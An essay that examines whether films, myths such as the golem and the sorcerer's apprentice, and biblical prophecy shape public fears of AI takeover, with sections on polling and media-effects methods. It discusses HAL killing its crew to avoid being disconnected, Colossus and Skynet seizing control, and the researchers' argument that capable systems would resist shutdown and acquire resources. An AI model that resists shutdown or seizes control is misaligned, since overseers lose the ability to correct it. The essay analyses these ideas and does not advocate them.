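# Science fiction, mythical creatures and prophecy in popular fears of autonomous AI and robots

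## The fear, the stories and how an influence could be shown

People often attribute the public's fear of artificial intelligence (AI) to films, above all James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984). In the film, an American military computer network called Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war to exterminate them. Decades later, when the survivors are about to defeat its machines, Skynet sends a robot in human form back to 1984 to kill the future mother of the survivors' leader.

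Claims about how much films have shaped the fear of AI vary in strength. In *The Terminator at 40*, Watts (2024) credits the film only with popularising the fear, which leaves open where it came from. Reason's *The Terminator*, a review written for the American magazine's issue on AI, goes further and argues that the popular idea of AI as a killer robot leaves the public "more freaked out about artificial intelligence than they should be." On becoming president of the British Science Association, the physicist Jim Al-Khalili warned that fear of a Terminator-style robot war could keep society from benefiting from the technology, according to Fox News. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, made a similar complaint about *I, Robot*, saying that people "need to move beyond what they saw in a Will Smith movie", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

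Most of these statements combine a claim about causes (the film produced the fear) with a claim about accuracy (the fear is exaggerated). Either claim can be true without the other, so evidence about where a fear came from does not by itself show whether it is justified. A child who learned about fire from a picture book is still right to be careful with matches, and people can exaggerate a danger they have never seen in a film.

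*The Terminator* is also only one takeover story, a story in which machines escape human control and rule, replace or kill people. People who trace the fear's roots often go back further, to legends of golems and demons, or to apocalypticism, the expectation that the present world will soon end in upheaval, often followed by a transformed one. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a Hungarian review of English-language research, argues that science fiction is not solely to blame, because the fears and hopes it plays on are much older than the genre.

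### What people are afraid of

People who fear AI may fear that machines will surpass humans, that machines will kill people, or that AI is already doing more ordinary harm, such as putting people out of work. Any of these could be true without the others. A machine that outdid every living scientist might hurt nobody. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack (campaigners call it a "killer robot"), needs only enough intelligence for its task. A firm can replace its clerks with software that is neither highly intelligent nor dangerous. At its largest scale, the fear that machines will kill people becomes fear of an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future.

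Pollsters measure some of this separately. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) follows two recurring surveys by the polling firm YouGov. In one, YouGov asks working Americans how worried they are that their jobs will be automated. In the other, it asks Americans whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. The second question measures expectation rather than fear, since a person can expect robots to surpass human intelligence and look forward to it.

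In a YouGov survey from December 2025, which Axios cites, 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. In March 2026, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that worry about job loss was still rising in June. "A threat to humanity" could bring to mind Skynet, a war that governments start with AI's help, or the slow loss of everybody's livelihood, so the 77% is not a count of people who expect a robot war.

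American governors who spoke to Axios described a similar mixture. Most said that voters fear what AI will do to children and jobs, and also find AI creepy. The reporters included surveillance, fakery, loss of control and the worry that AI will start wars under creepiness, and only some of these resemble a takeover story.

Public argument tends to blur these differences. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an interviewer in July 2026 that the end of humanity through AI was "complete nonsense". He said the same about the loss of half of American jobs, and warned policymakers against futures that were "science fiction". But a labour economist could refute the jobs forecast without addressing extinction, and only extinction is the plot of *The Terminator*. If the film did frighten people, its effect should be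 clearest on the fear of being surpassed or killed. A rise in worry about layoffs is weak evidence of the film's influence.

### How a story could matter

The simplest possibility is that a story changes what people believe. Critics of *The Terminator* usually have this in mind. *The case for Terminator analogies*, an essay by the American journalist Matthew Yglesias on Slow Boring, quotes a BBC article that compared the film with *Jaws* because *Jaws* gave its audience a wrong idea of sharks and *The Terminator* supposedly did the same for AI.

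A story might instead supply the images and words people think in, without changing how afraid they are. For example, the two best-known Terminator films give different accounts of what went wrong. In the 1984 film, Skynet is meant to defend against threats and comes to treat all of humanity as one. In the 1991 sequel, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. BBC's *How 1984's The Terminator predicted our AI fears* connects this difference with a real disagreement. Laypeople are likely to imagine a rebellious, malevolent machine. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the idea of existential risk from AI, worries more about careless programming, which could lead a machine to follow its instructions to ruinous extremes, like the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*. The sequel could lead a viewer to worry about malice without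 changing how worried they are overall.

Stories could also affect whether people trust those who warn them. When AI researchers or developers publicly warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, listeners may find the warning less credible because it sounds like the plot of a film. Bostrom has admitted to being teased at home about "the Terminator and the robot army", the BBC reports. The media scholar Jenny Kitzinger, whose work Pintér summarises, described a related habit among scientists as the "sci-fi alibi". Kitzinger argued that scientists blame fiction for the public's worries about new technologies and can then dismiss those worries without a proper debate. The argument drew on interviews with scientists and policymakers and an analysis of documents and media coverage. Kitzinger was writing about ordinary people's concerns, but Huang used much the same argument against warnings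 from fellow executives.

Yglesias thinks the resemblance can help people who warn about AI. When a stranger asks an AI safety researcher whether the job is about "the Terminator", he would have the researcher answer "basically", then explain that the worry is Skynet's decision to treat humanity as the threat, not androids carrying shotguns. The journalist Kelsey Piper disliked the analogy when Yglesias proposed it. Whether the analogy helps depends on how listeners respond, and Slow Boring argues for it without testing their response.

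An invented person shows how far belief, vocabulary and trust can come apart. Marta, a bookkeeper, saw *The Terminator* as a teenager.

- Perhaps the film left Marta with a lasting suspicion that military computers could turn on people. She has long forgotten where she got the idea, never mentions Skynet, and gives a professor who warns about AI the same hearing as any other professor. Only her beliefs have changed.
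- Or Marta thinks a machine uprising is impossible and always did. When her office installs new accounting software she announces that Skynet has arrived, and everyone understands that she is worried about her job. The film has given her a word.
- Or she has no settled view of AI and no use for film jokes. Then a computer scientist says on television that AI could kill everyone, Marta recognises the story, and she decides that the speaker has seen too many films. Her estimate of the danger stays where it was, though without the film she might have raised it.

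In the last case, *The Terminator* has made Marta less afraid than she would otherwise have been. The same film could frighten some people directly and reassure others by discrediting the people who warn them, so an average across both groups might show very little effect.

### Four terms from media research

Researchers who study such influences distinguish several processes, and a finding about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

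Cultivation is the gradual shaping of beliefs by long exposure to recurring media portrayals, either across all media or within one genre. George Gerbner developed the idea in the 1970s from research on television, suspecting that people who watched a lot of violence would come to think the world more dangerous than it is. Applied to AI, the idea would imply that someone who has spent thirty years watching films in which the computer is the villain comes to expect the same of real computers.

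Framing means presenting an issue through a storyline that suggests what it is about and how to judge it. In the Pandora's box frame, a technology releases dangers that nobody can take back. Its usual rival is the social progress frame, in which the technology solves problems and improves lives. Newspapers can use either frame without drawing on a film. One might introduce a hospital's new diagnostic system as the end of waiting lists, and another as something the doctors will never be able to switch off.

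Priming, a much smaller influence, means bringing an idea to mind just before a question to see whether the answer changes. A pollster who asks about favourite robot films and then about military drones may get different answers about drones from one who starts with the weather. Such a difference would show that the idea came easily to mind at that moment, and the effect might fade within hours.

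Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Psychologists think it makes the story's message more persuasive, partly because absorbed viewers raise fewer objections. For example, a viewer gripped by Sarah Connor's flight from the robot may not question whether Skynet's reasoning makes sense.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Comparing texts can establish that a writer or film-maker borrowed from an earlier work. Cameron saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* as a child, and the BBC interprets the robot's red eyes as a homage to HAL, the murderous computer in that film. We can learn about film-makers from such evidence, but almost nothing about audiences. Political records are similarly limited, because they can show that a campaigner played a film clip to diplomats but can hardly show what the diplomats would have done without it.

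Researchers can count films and articles to measure how much material about AI is available to the public. *R2 or T2?*, an issue of OpenAI's policy newsletter, cites an estimate that nearly 15% of films made this decade depict AI in some way, up from about 5% in the early 2000s. A large supply makes cultivation (the gradual shaping of beliefs by repeated exposure to media) possible, but a count cannot show whether viewers paid attention or what they took away from the films.

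Surveys can show an association between watching more science fiction and being more afraid, but the fear may have led to the viewing, which is called reverse causation. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 adults are anxious about technology, and that films have no effect on anyone. Anxious people are more drawn to dystopian films, so half of them watch such films often, compared with a quarter of everyone else. The frequent viewers are then 100 anxious people and 200 calm ones, so 33% of them are anxious. Among the 700 who seldom watch, 100 are anxious, or 14%. A survey of these people would show that frequent viewers are more than twice as likely to be anxious, but it would be wrong to conclude that dystopian films cause fear.

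People's choice of films can also hide a real effect. In this example, 400 of the 1,000 people are technology enthusiasts. Without science fiction, 10% of the enthusiasts and 30% of the other 600 would fear AI. Regular viewing raises the share who are afraid by ten percentage points in both groups, but 300 of the enthusiasts are regular viewers, compared with only 150 of the others. As a result, 120 of the 450 regular viewers are afraid (27%), compared with 145 of the 550 other people (26%). The survey shows almost no difference, even though the films have frightened 45 people.

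Statisticians could uncover the effect here by comparing enthusiasts only with other enthusiasts, but this method works only for traits that the survey measured. Interviewing the same people again over several years would help more, because it could show whether the viewing or the fear came first. Pintér found that research on science fiction and AI lacks such long-term studies.

Asking people whether films have influenced them does not solve the problem, because they can only report what they believe about themselves. When OpenAI and a polling partner asked 1,000 American adults about portrayals of AI on screen, 29% said these made them optimistic about real AI, 28% said they made them pessimistic, and 42% said they had no effect either way. Marta would sincerely answer "no effect" if she had forgotten where her suspicion came from.

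Interviews and focus groups are better at showing how people use a story once they know it. Pintér describes British focus groups on other new technologies in which participants often brought up science fiction, frequently as a joke, in criticism, or as shorthand for deeply held convictions. A questionnaire that only counted mentions of films would miss the irony. But interviews cannot show what the same participants would think if they had never seen the films.

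To establish causes, researchers need experiments with a comparison group. If they randomly assign people to see either a frightening clip or a neutral one, each group should have about as many anxious people and enthusiasts as the other, so a later difference in opinion probably comes from the clip. Pintér discusses a study by Ardra P. Kumar and S. Rukmini in which 128 engineering students answered questions after watching science-fiction films and reading an article about humans and robots. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Pintér objects that the study does not report what the students thought beforehand, so we cannot tell from this figure whether the films changed anyone's mind.

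Even a well-designed experiment usually measures the effect of a few minutes' exposure soon afterwards, whereas cultivation is supposed to take years. With a film as famous as *The Terminator*, many people in the comparison group will also have known the story since childhood, even though they did not see the film that day. The experiment could therefore find only a small difference between the groups even if the story had strongly influenced both of them years earlier.

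## Mythical creatures and fictional machines as models of danger

Most adults have known a story about a dangerous creature or machine since childhood, but the danger differs from story to story. In some, a servant follows an order too faithfully, and in others, a creature takes revenge on a maker who treated it badly. Engineers and philosophers have used both plots to explain real risks, and a reader who confuses them will expect the wrong behavior from a machine.

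Not all old stories about artificial servants are warnings. In the *Iliad*, the god Hephaestus forges golden women who help him move around his workshop, and nothing goes wrong. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* mentions these women alongside Talos, a bronze giant who protects Europa on Crete in a Greek epic of about 300 BCE. Most of the tales that people now bring up in arguments about AI do end in disaster. These can be grouped fairly well by the cause of the disaster, although some of the most famous fit more than one group.

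### Servants that obey too literally

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a sorcerer goes out and leaves a boy to fill the water barrel. The boy is lazy and uses a partly remembered spell to make a broom fetch the water for him. The broom works quickly and well, but when the barrel overflows, the boy does not know the words to stop it. He is close to drowning when the sorcerer comes home. The broom does what the boy told it to do, without malice or malfunction, but he did not tell it when to stop.

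The golem of Jewish legend is a similar servant, a man of clay whom Rabbi Loew of Prague brings to life. In a version that Yudl Rosenberg published in 1909, the rabbi's wife sends the golem for water and it floods the house because nobody tells it to stop. In other versions it runs wild for other reasons, so the golem is a less consistent example of literal obedience than the broom.

W. W. Jacobs' short story *The Monkey's Paw* is a particularly cruel tale of this kind. An elderly couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that he has died in an accident and that the company, without admitting responsibility, is offering them £200. They wish him back to life, hear knocking in the dark, and use their last wish to send away whatever is at the door.

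The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), discussed these tales in a scientific journal article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He wanted to refute the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His counterexample was a checkers program that reviewed its past games and changed the weight it gave to different features of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

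Wiener argued that the designer of such a machine no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its decisions, and that the machine may act faster than anyone can check them. He illustrated the problem of speed with the sorcerer's apprentice, who might have drowned before finding the counter-spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Its owner could go bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

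Four years later, in the book *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener applied the monkey's paw to nuclear war. He expected learning machines to follow instructions as literally as magic does, which grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". A machine trained to win a war game will pursue victory as the rules define it, even if its own side dies out, unless the programmer has included survival in the definition of winning.

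Wiener did not rely on more careful wording alone. He observed that people usually pursue a wish in stages and can turn back when an intermediate result looks wrong, but that a machine nobody can inspect until it has finished removes that chance. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over. He also doubted that fail-safe devices would be enough, because engineers can design them only against dangers they have already recognised.

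Not all of Wiener's examples fit his point about literal-minded magic. He included the tale of the fisherman and the jinni, from the *Thousand and One Nights*, but that jinni grants no wish, and the story is about its resentment. It has been sealed in a jar for so long that it has sworn to kill whoever frees it, and the fisherman survives by flattering it back inside. The golem of Wiener's title also has little to do with literal obedience. He used it as the older counterpart of the machine, a thing made by people that acts by itself.

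The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, later put the comparison in mathematical terms. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) argues that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about some of those. Russell called this the old story of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food did too.

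A car journey shows why the extremes appear. Suppose a car's software has to cover 90 kilometres, and its only objective is to arrive soon. The trip takes 90 minutes at 60 kilometres an hour and 30 minutes at the car's top speed of 180. Driving also uses fuel and puts pedestrians at risk, but the objective includes neither, so the software chooses 180, and fuel use and risk rise to about the highest levels the car can produce. Here *n* is three (time, fuel and risk) and *k* is one. The software sacrifices safety only because doing so saves time. It would not change the car's colour, because repainting the car would not make it faster.

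The stories of the genie and the broom illustrate well how a machine could cause harm without hating anyone, but they mislead in other ways. They make the problem look like one of phrasing, as if a carefully worded wish would be safe. They also tend to depict a servant with great powers and no understanding. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, retells the Midas comparison with a household robot that finds no meat in the kitchen and cooks the cat, because it does not grasp that the cat's sentimental value exceeds its nutritional value. Present-day chatbots can explain why a family does not want to eat its cat, so the harder question with such systems is whether they will act on what they understand.

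The tales can also be too comforting, because their characters often get a chance to stop or undo the harm. Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015), a report on a lecture by Russell, recalls the rule that the third wish is always to undo the first two. Similarly, the sorcerer comes home in time to stop the spell his apprentice can't control. Wiener worried about machines whose actions would be too fast and too irrevocable for anyone to undo.

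### Creatures that turn on their makers

The scientist in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) gives life to a creature and abandons it in horror. The creature teaches itself to speak and read, but people drive it away wherever it goes, and it begins to kill the people its maker loves. Shelley leaves little doubt that the neglect came before the killing. Popular use of "Frankenstein" leaves out the neglect and keeps only the idea that a creation will destroy its creator.

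In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the rebels resent a whole class of masters. Rossum's Universal Robots, a firm on a remote island, sells artificial workers made of a synthetic living substance. They seem to have no wishes, so nobody pays them. Factories dismiss their human workers, governments arm the Robots as soldiers, and people stop having children. Helena Glory, who came to the island hoping to free the Robots, persuades one of the firm's scientists to make some of them more human. The changed Robots despise masters who give orders and do no work. They lead an uprising that kills every human except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

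The firm wanted workers with human abilities but without human wishes. Its failure to separate the two causes the disaster, rather than a badly worded order. Wiener saw the same contradiction in slavery. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help but also completely obedient, and "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher, enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, who ends up directing his master's actions. More capable machines might come to dominate their owners in the same way.

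In *God and Golem, Inc.*, Wiener used the comparison to criticize the machines' owners. He mentioned *R.U.R.* when describing a kind of manager who is delighted by machines because they never talk back. He thought machines attract such managers partly because a manager can leave a dangerous decision to a device and avoid responsibility for it. This criticism does not assume that any machine will ever rebel.

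The slave is a less reliable guide to machines, because he had interests of his own before anyone enslaved him, and good reasons for anger. An engineer who took the comparison literally would check an AI system for resentment and might feel safe after finding none. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford rejected such stories outright in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), calling Frankenstein "an enduring icon, but a misleading one". He wrote that there is no chance that a well-designed self-driving car will suddenly and deliberately kill its passenger. He also considered unforeseen side effects and trusted sceptical inspectors to catch them. His argument is a good answer to the monster but a weaker one to the broom, because inspection can come too late, as Wiener argued in his point about speed.

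### Machines that treat people as a threat or an obstacle

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the computer HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. HAL reports that a part of the antenna system is about to fail. The two astronauts who are awake, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, examine the part and find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a small pod, where HAL cannot hear them, and agree to disconnect the computer if it proves wrong. HAL reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole while he is working outside, switches off the life support of three crew members in hibernation, and refuses to let Bowman back in, saying that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise. Bowman forces his way in through an emergency airlock and shuts HAL down by removing its memory units.

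HAL kills because the crew have become an obstacle to its mission, not out of revenge or on anyone's orders. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American missile-control computer joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make both governments obey. Skynet, in *The Terminator*, classes all of humanity as a threat. The machines of *The Matrix* (1999) have already won their war and keep people alive in a simulated world as a source of energy.

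AI researchers have used HAL to explain how a harmless goal could lead to dangerous behaviour. AI systems often break a hard problem into smaller ones, so a computer told to keep a mission going might, in Boing Boing's summary, set itself the smaller problem of keeping itself running at all costs. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* includes the more general claim that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. A machine needs no fear of death to behave this way, because it cannot deliver a parcel, for example, once somebody has switched it off.

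But HAL does seem afraid when it pleads with Bowman and tells him it can feel its mind going, and the film never makes clear why it misreported the antenna's condition. A viewer could easily conclude that a computer must have feelings to resist being switched off, whereas the researchers use HAL to teach that it can resist without them.

*The Terminator* distorts the argument further, according to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), a review of the debate about whether machines will one day far exceed human intelligence. The review says some science fiction has improved our understanding of AI's risks, and it praises *2001* and *Ex Machina* for their subtler machines. But it objects that the popular idea has become synonymous with a malevolent AI sending out robots to gun down crowds. Most of the essayists it covers explicitly reject this scenario, and those who warn about AI emphasize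 machines that are indifferent to people. Skynet itself attacks for a less malevolent reason, but viewers are more likely to remember the robots.

### Demons and shoggoths

Elon Musk, whose companies include Tesla and SpaceX, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 that developing AI was like summoning a demon. His comparison was mainly about the summoner, who in the stories Musk had in mind is wrongly sure that he can control the demon with a pentagram and holy water. Law & Liberty's *Should We Fear Our Machine Overlords?* links Musk's demon to a fear that goes back to Frankenstein's monster and the Romantic era, but argues that Musk is too serious a person to dismiss for that reason.

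The demon comparison illustrates overconfidence clearly, but it leaves out almost everything that AI developers do. A demon is complete and evil before anyone summons it, whereas developers choose the data, the training and the tests, and can change them. The comparison also doesn't explain why control would fail, whereas the sorcerer's apprentice loses control because he forgets a particular spell.

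Wiener had used the term "sorcery" differently, to mean the use of great powers for selfish or destructive purposes. His modern examples were automation for personal profit and nuclear war. In that comparison the danger comes from the people who use the technology, and the machine need not have aims of its own.

Since late 2022, people who work on AI have also shared drawings of a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936). In the novel, explorers find a ruined city in Antarctica and learn from its carvings about the beings from space who built it. The builders bred shoggoths as labourers. These were huge masses of jelly that obeyed hypnotic commands and could grow whatever limbs or eyes a task required. Over millions of years, the shoggoths developed stubborn wills of their own and learned to imitate their masters' voices, then rebelled and were defeated.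 The explorers meet a shoggoth in the tunnels long after the builders have disappeared, and it is still calling out in their voices.

The drawings usually show a mass of eyes and tentacles behind a small smiling mask. They represent a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Developers first train such a model to predict enormous quantities of text, then train it further to be helpful and polite. The mask stands for the politeness and the monster for everything else the model may have learned, which nobody understands well. The joke is more about the model's strangeness than about malice.

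The image of a language model as a masked shoggoth is misleading because a mask leaves the face beneath it unchanged, while later training alters the same network that learned to predict text. There may be no single true character underneath, friendly or hostile. The drawings also keep only the appearance of Lovecraft's shoggoths and omit his plot, in which they were slaves who revolted, like Čapek's Robots.

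### Samuel Butler's joke

The best-documented example of fiction entering serious argument begins with Samuel Butler, who said he was joking. Butler was an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, and he obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived there. *Babbage Meets Darwin* relates that he published a dialogue about Darwin's theory in a Christchurch newspaper in 1862 and sent the paper a letter about machines, signed "Cellarius", in June 1863.

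In *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life and wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors." He argued that machines had developed from the lever to the steamship far faster than animals had ever evolved, and that people's choice of useful machines had shaped them as natural selection had shaped animals. He traced the small watch back to the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People were constantly giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, and self-regulation would one day be to machines what intellect had been to humanity.

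Butler describes a comfortable future in which people are to machines what horses and dogs are to people. The machines treat people kindly because they need somebody to feed, repair and reproduce them. Butler nevertheless ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine. He adds that anyone who calls this impossible proves that human servitude has already begun.

None of the four plots fits this letter. Its machines win because people find them useful and keep improving them. Nobody summons them, and they do not misunderstand an order, avenge an injury or calculate that people are in the way. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* reports that the letter circulated again on social media after a researcher at an AI policy institute posted it. Butler's humans become well-treated pets, so the word "doom" fits only if the reader thinks that being a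 pet would be a disaster.

Butler worked the idea into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country that has destroyed most of its machines for fear of them. Some critics thought he was laughing at Darwin, so he wrote to Darwin to explain. In that letter, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, he called the theory that machines would supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it for fun and put it in the novel to show how a little ingenuity could make an absurd proposition plausible. His hidden target was a work of theology, Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion*. The letter is good but imperfect evidence, because Butler was apologising to a man he admired and had a motive for making the chapter sound harmless. Still, it counts against Slashdot's statement that he later publicly embraced his position.

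Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had loved *Erewhon* since his youth. His mother thought it had possibly set him thinking about building an intelligent machine, and he listed its chapters on machines in the references of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. In a 1951 talk for BBC radio, Turing argued that thinking machines would not die, could sharpen their wits by talking to one another and would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*.

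Turing took from Butler both a plot and the idea that human choice could play the part of natural selection in the development of machines. In his 1950 paper, he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and compared the process to evolution. The machine's structure corresponded to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing added his own reason for expecting rapid progress, which was that an intelligent experimenter could select improvements much faster than nature does.

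Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant the prediction. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed it as "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot took it as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Another of Turing's talks from 1951 suggests that he had in mind humanity being surpassed rather than exterminated. He expected humanity to feel "greatly humbled" even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at the right moments, and he compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat.

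Wiener also cited Butler by name and treated his idea as a prediction that people had wrongly laughed at. He argued that the machines of Butler's day had only power, while those of 1960 had begun to think and communicate, so the old reasons for confidence no longer applied. Butler had called his own idea absurd, but within ninety years two leading scientists were discussing it in public as a possibility. His analogy explains how people could lose control without a battle, but it misleads when readers conclude that machines, like animals, must want to survive and multiply. Butler himself conceded that machines depended on people to reproduce.

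### Hopes, helpful robots and Asimov's objection

People who blame fiction for the fear of AI often write as though fiction about AI were all of one kind. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, two researchers at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what they found into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| What people hope AI will bring | What they fear instead |
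|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turning against us |

Control connects the two columns. An army of robots gives its owner power but becomes a threat if it stops obeying. Most takeover stories belong under uprising, which is only one of the eight categories. Butler's machines would fit better between ease and obsolescence.

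Cave and Dihal matched every hope with a fear, so the table's equal columns reflect the design of the classification and do not show that hopeful and fearful works are equally common or popular. They also argued that these hopes and fears can influence how people develop and regulate AI, but they could not test this by reading 300 works. In *Scary Robots*, Cave and Coughlan later presented eight narratives, four optimistic and four pessimistic, to a representative sample of the British public.

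Mixing fiction with non-fiction complicates surveys of these fears. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which classifies decisions made by AIs and robots, includes both a novel in which an AI hides from other AIs and Shoshana Zuboff's account of how Facebook's algorithms choose what users see. Zuboff's account is a complaint about an existing company, and it would be a mistake to attribute it to science fiction.

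In a 2013 post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter listed killer robots that audiences are supposed to like. Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*, kills five people in a single film but also paints and keeps a cat. R2-D2 of *Star Wars* carries an electric shock arm. The heroic robots of *Transformers* fight for justice with little regard for the damage they cause, and the reprogrammed Terminator of the 1991 sequel protects a child and then sacrifices itself. Carpenter asked why the robot uprising has become the politically important story when Hollywood offers so many kinds of armed robot. She guessed that it was because people already worry about the ethics of machines that kill.

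Readers of the blog were not convinced. One replied that the good robots mostly want to be human, or have been programmed to, and that audiences excuse their killing for that reason. Another pointed out that good robots are often considered good because they destroy bad ones, which is a weak argument for robots in general. Data even has an evil twin. These are fair objections to judging films by listing their characters.

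The balance between frightening and friendly machines also differs between countries and professions. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the aggressive machines of Western stories with Japanese fiction, where an intelligent machine is more often a friend or a tool, like the robot cat Doraemon. AI researchers who mention fictional robots in their articles mostly do so in a utopian context, according to doc.surf's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*. These researchers have presumably seen the frightening films as well, so knowing such stories does not force people to think of AI the way the stories portray it.

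The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov made the best-known protest against stories of rebellious robots. He was tired of plots in which a robot destroys its maker as a punishment for meddling with creation, and he called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex". He argued that people would build safeguards into robots, just as they put handles on knives and insulation on wires. Asimov's robots obey Three Laws: never to harm a human being or let one come to harm through inaction, to obey human orders unless this conflicts with the first law, and to protect their own existence unless this conflicts with the other two.

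Asimov then spent decades writing stories in which the safeguards cause trouble. In *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. The manufacturer has strengthened this model's third law, which requires it to protect itself. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong third law balance exactly, so the robot runs in circles while the men's protection against the heat begins to fail. One of them has to walk into danger so that the first law will override the others. Like Goethe's broom, the robot means no harm. Asimov's objection applies to the vengeful creature, but his own story still shows the danger of a servant that follows its instructions literally.

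### What a shared plot can show

Turing cites *Erewhon* and Wiener retells *The Monkey's Paw*, so we know that they had read the stories. We can test whether their arguments depend on the stories by leaving the stories out. Without the apprentice, Wiener still has the checkers program that beat its programmer and the factory full of bottles. Russell's claim about neglected variables depends on mathematics, and the genie only makes it easier to remember. If we remove the demon from Musk's comparison, only the claim that developers overestimate their control remains, and that claim needs other support.

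An unacknowledged resemblance is even weaker evidence. Rosenberg's golem and Goethe's broom both flood a house by fetching too much water. We cannot tell from the plots alone whether Rosenberg knew the poem, both writers drew on older folk tales, or each noticed independently what goes wrong when a tireless servant has no instruction to stop.

Larger claims about inheritance face the same difficulty. *Culture in the Code* (2026) traces a myth in which artificial beings either serve obediently or turn on their creators, from Talos and Pandora to present-day Silicon Valley. It suggests that this inheritance may explain why those who expect AI to bring extinction and those who expect it to bring flourishing both consider human-level AI inevitable. It also argues that mid-twentieth-century science fiction in English probably did most to shape the stories Silicon Valley tells about itself. That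 may be right, but Butler had already described machines as humanity's successors by 1863. Both groups might also expect human-level AI because they have watched computers improve.

People rarely record where their fears come from. Someone who is afraid of being replaced by a machine may have learned the fear from *R.U.R.*, from a film that borrowed its plot, or from being laid off. A fear can resemble a story without coming from it. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions Sakyo Komatsu's *Virus*, a Japanese novel that closely resembles the COVID-19 pandemic, but millions of people who feared infection in 2020 had never heard of it.

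## Religious prophecy and expectations of the end of the world

Some people who fear AI can name the Bible passage their fear comes from. Christians who connect AI with the end of the world usually start from chapter 13 of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible. Most scholars date Revelation to the late first century.

### The beast, the image and the mark

In that chapter, a visionary called John watches a beast with seven heads and ten horns rise from the sea and take power over every nation. A second beast comes out of the earth and works miracles on its behalf. It persuades people to make an image of the sea beast and gives the image breath, so that it can speak. Anyone who refuses to worship the image must die. Everyone has to take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it. The mark is the beast's name or the number of that name, 666.

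In the Bible, the word "Antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, not in Revelation. One of the letters says that many antichrists have already come. *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay by the investor Peter Thiel and Sam Wolfe in *First Things*, traces the figure back to the Book of Daniel. Daniel foresaw a "little horn" with human eyes and a boastful mouth, a king who would rule the world for three and a half years before the end. Early Christian writers took this king to be the Antichrist, and later tradition merged him with the sea beast of Revelation and the "man of sin" in Paul's letters.

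Many biblical scholars think the sea beast stands for the Roman Empire and 666 for the emperor Nero. Hebrew letters also serve as numbers, and those in *Neron Kaisar* (Nero Caesar) add up to 666 (50 + 200 + 6 + 50 + 100 + 60 + 200). A few early manuscripts have 616 instead, which is the total when the name follows the Latin form and drops the final *n*, worth 50. If these scholars are right, John was writing about his own time, not about computers.

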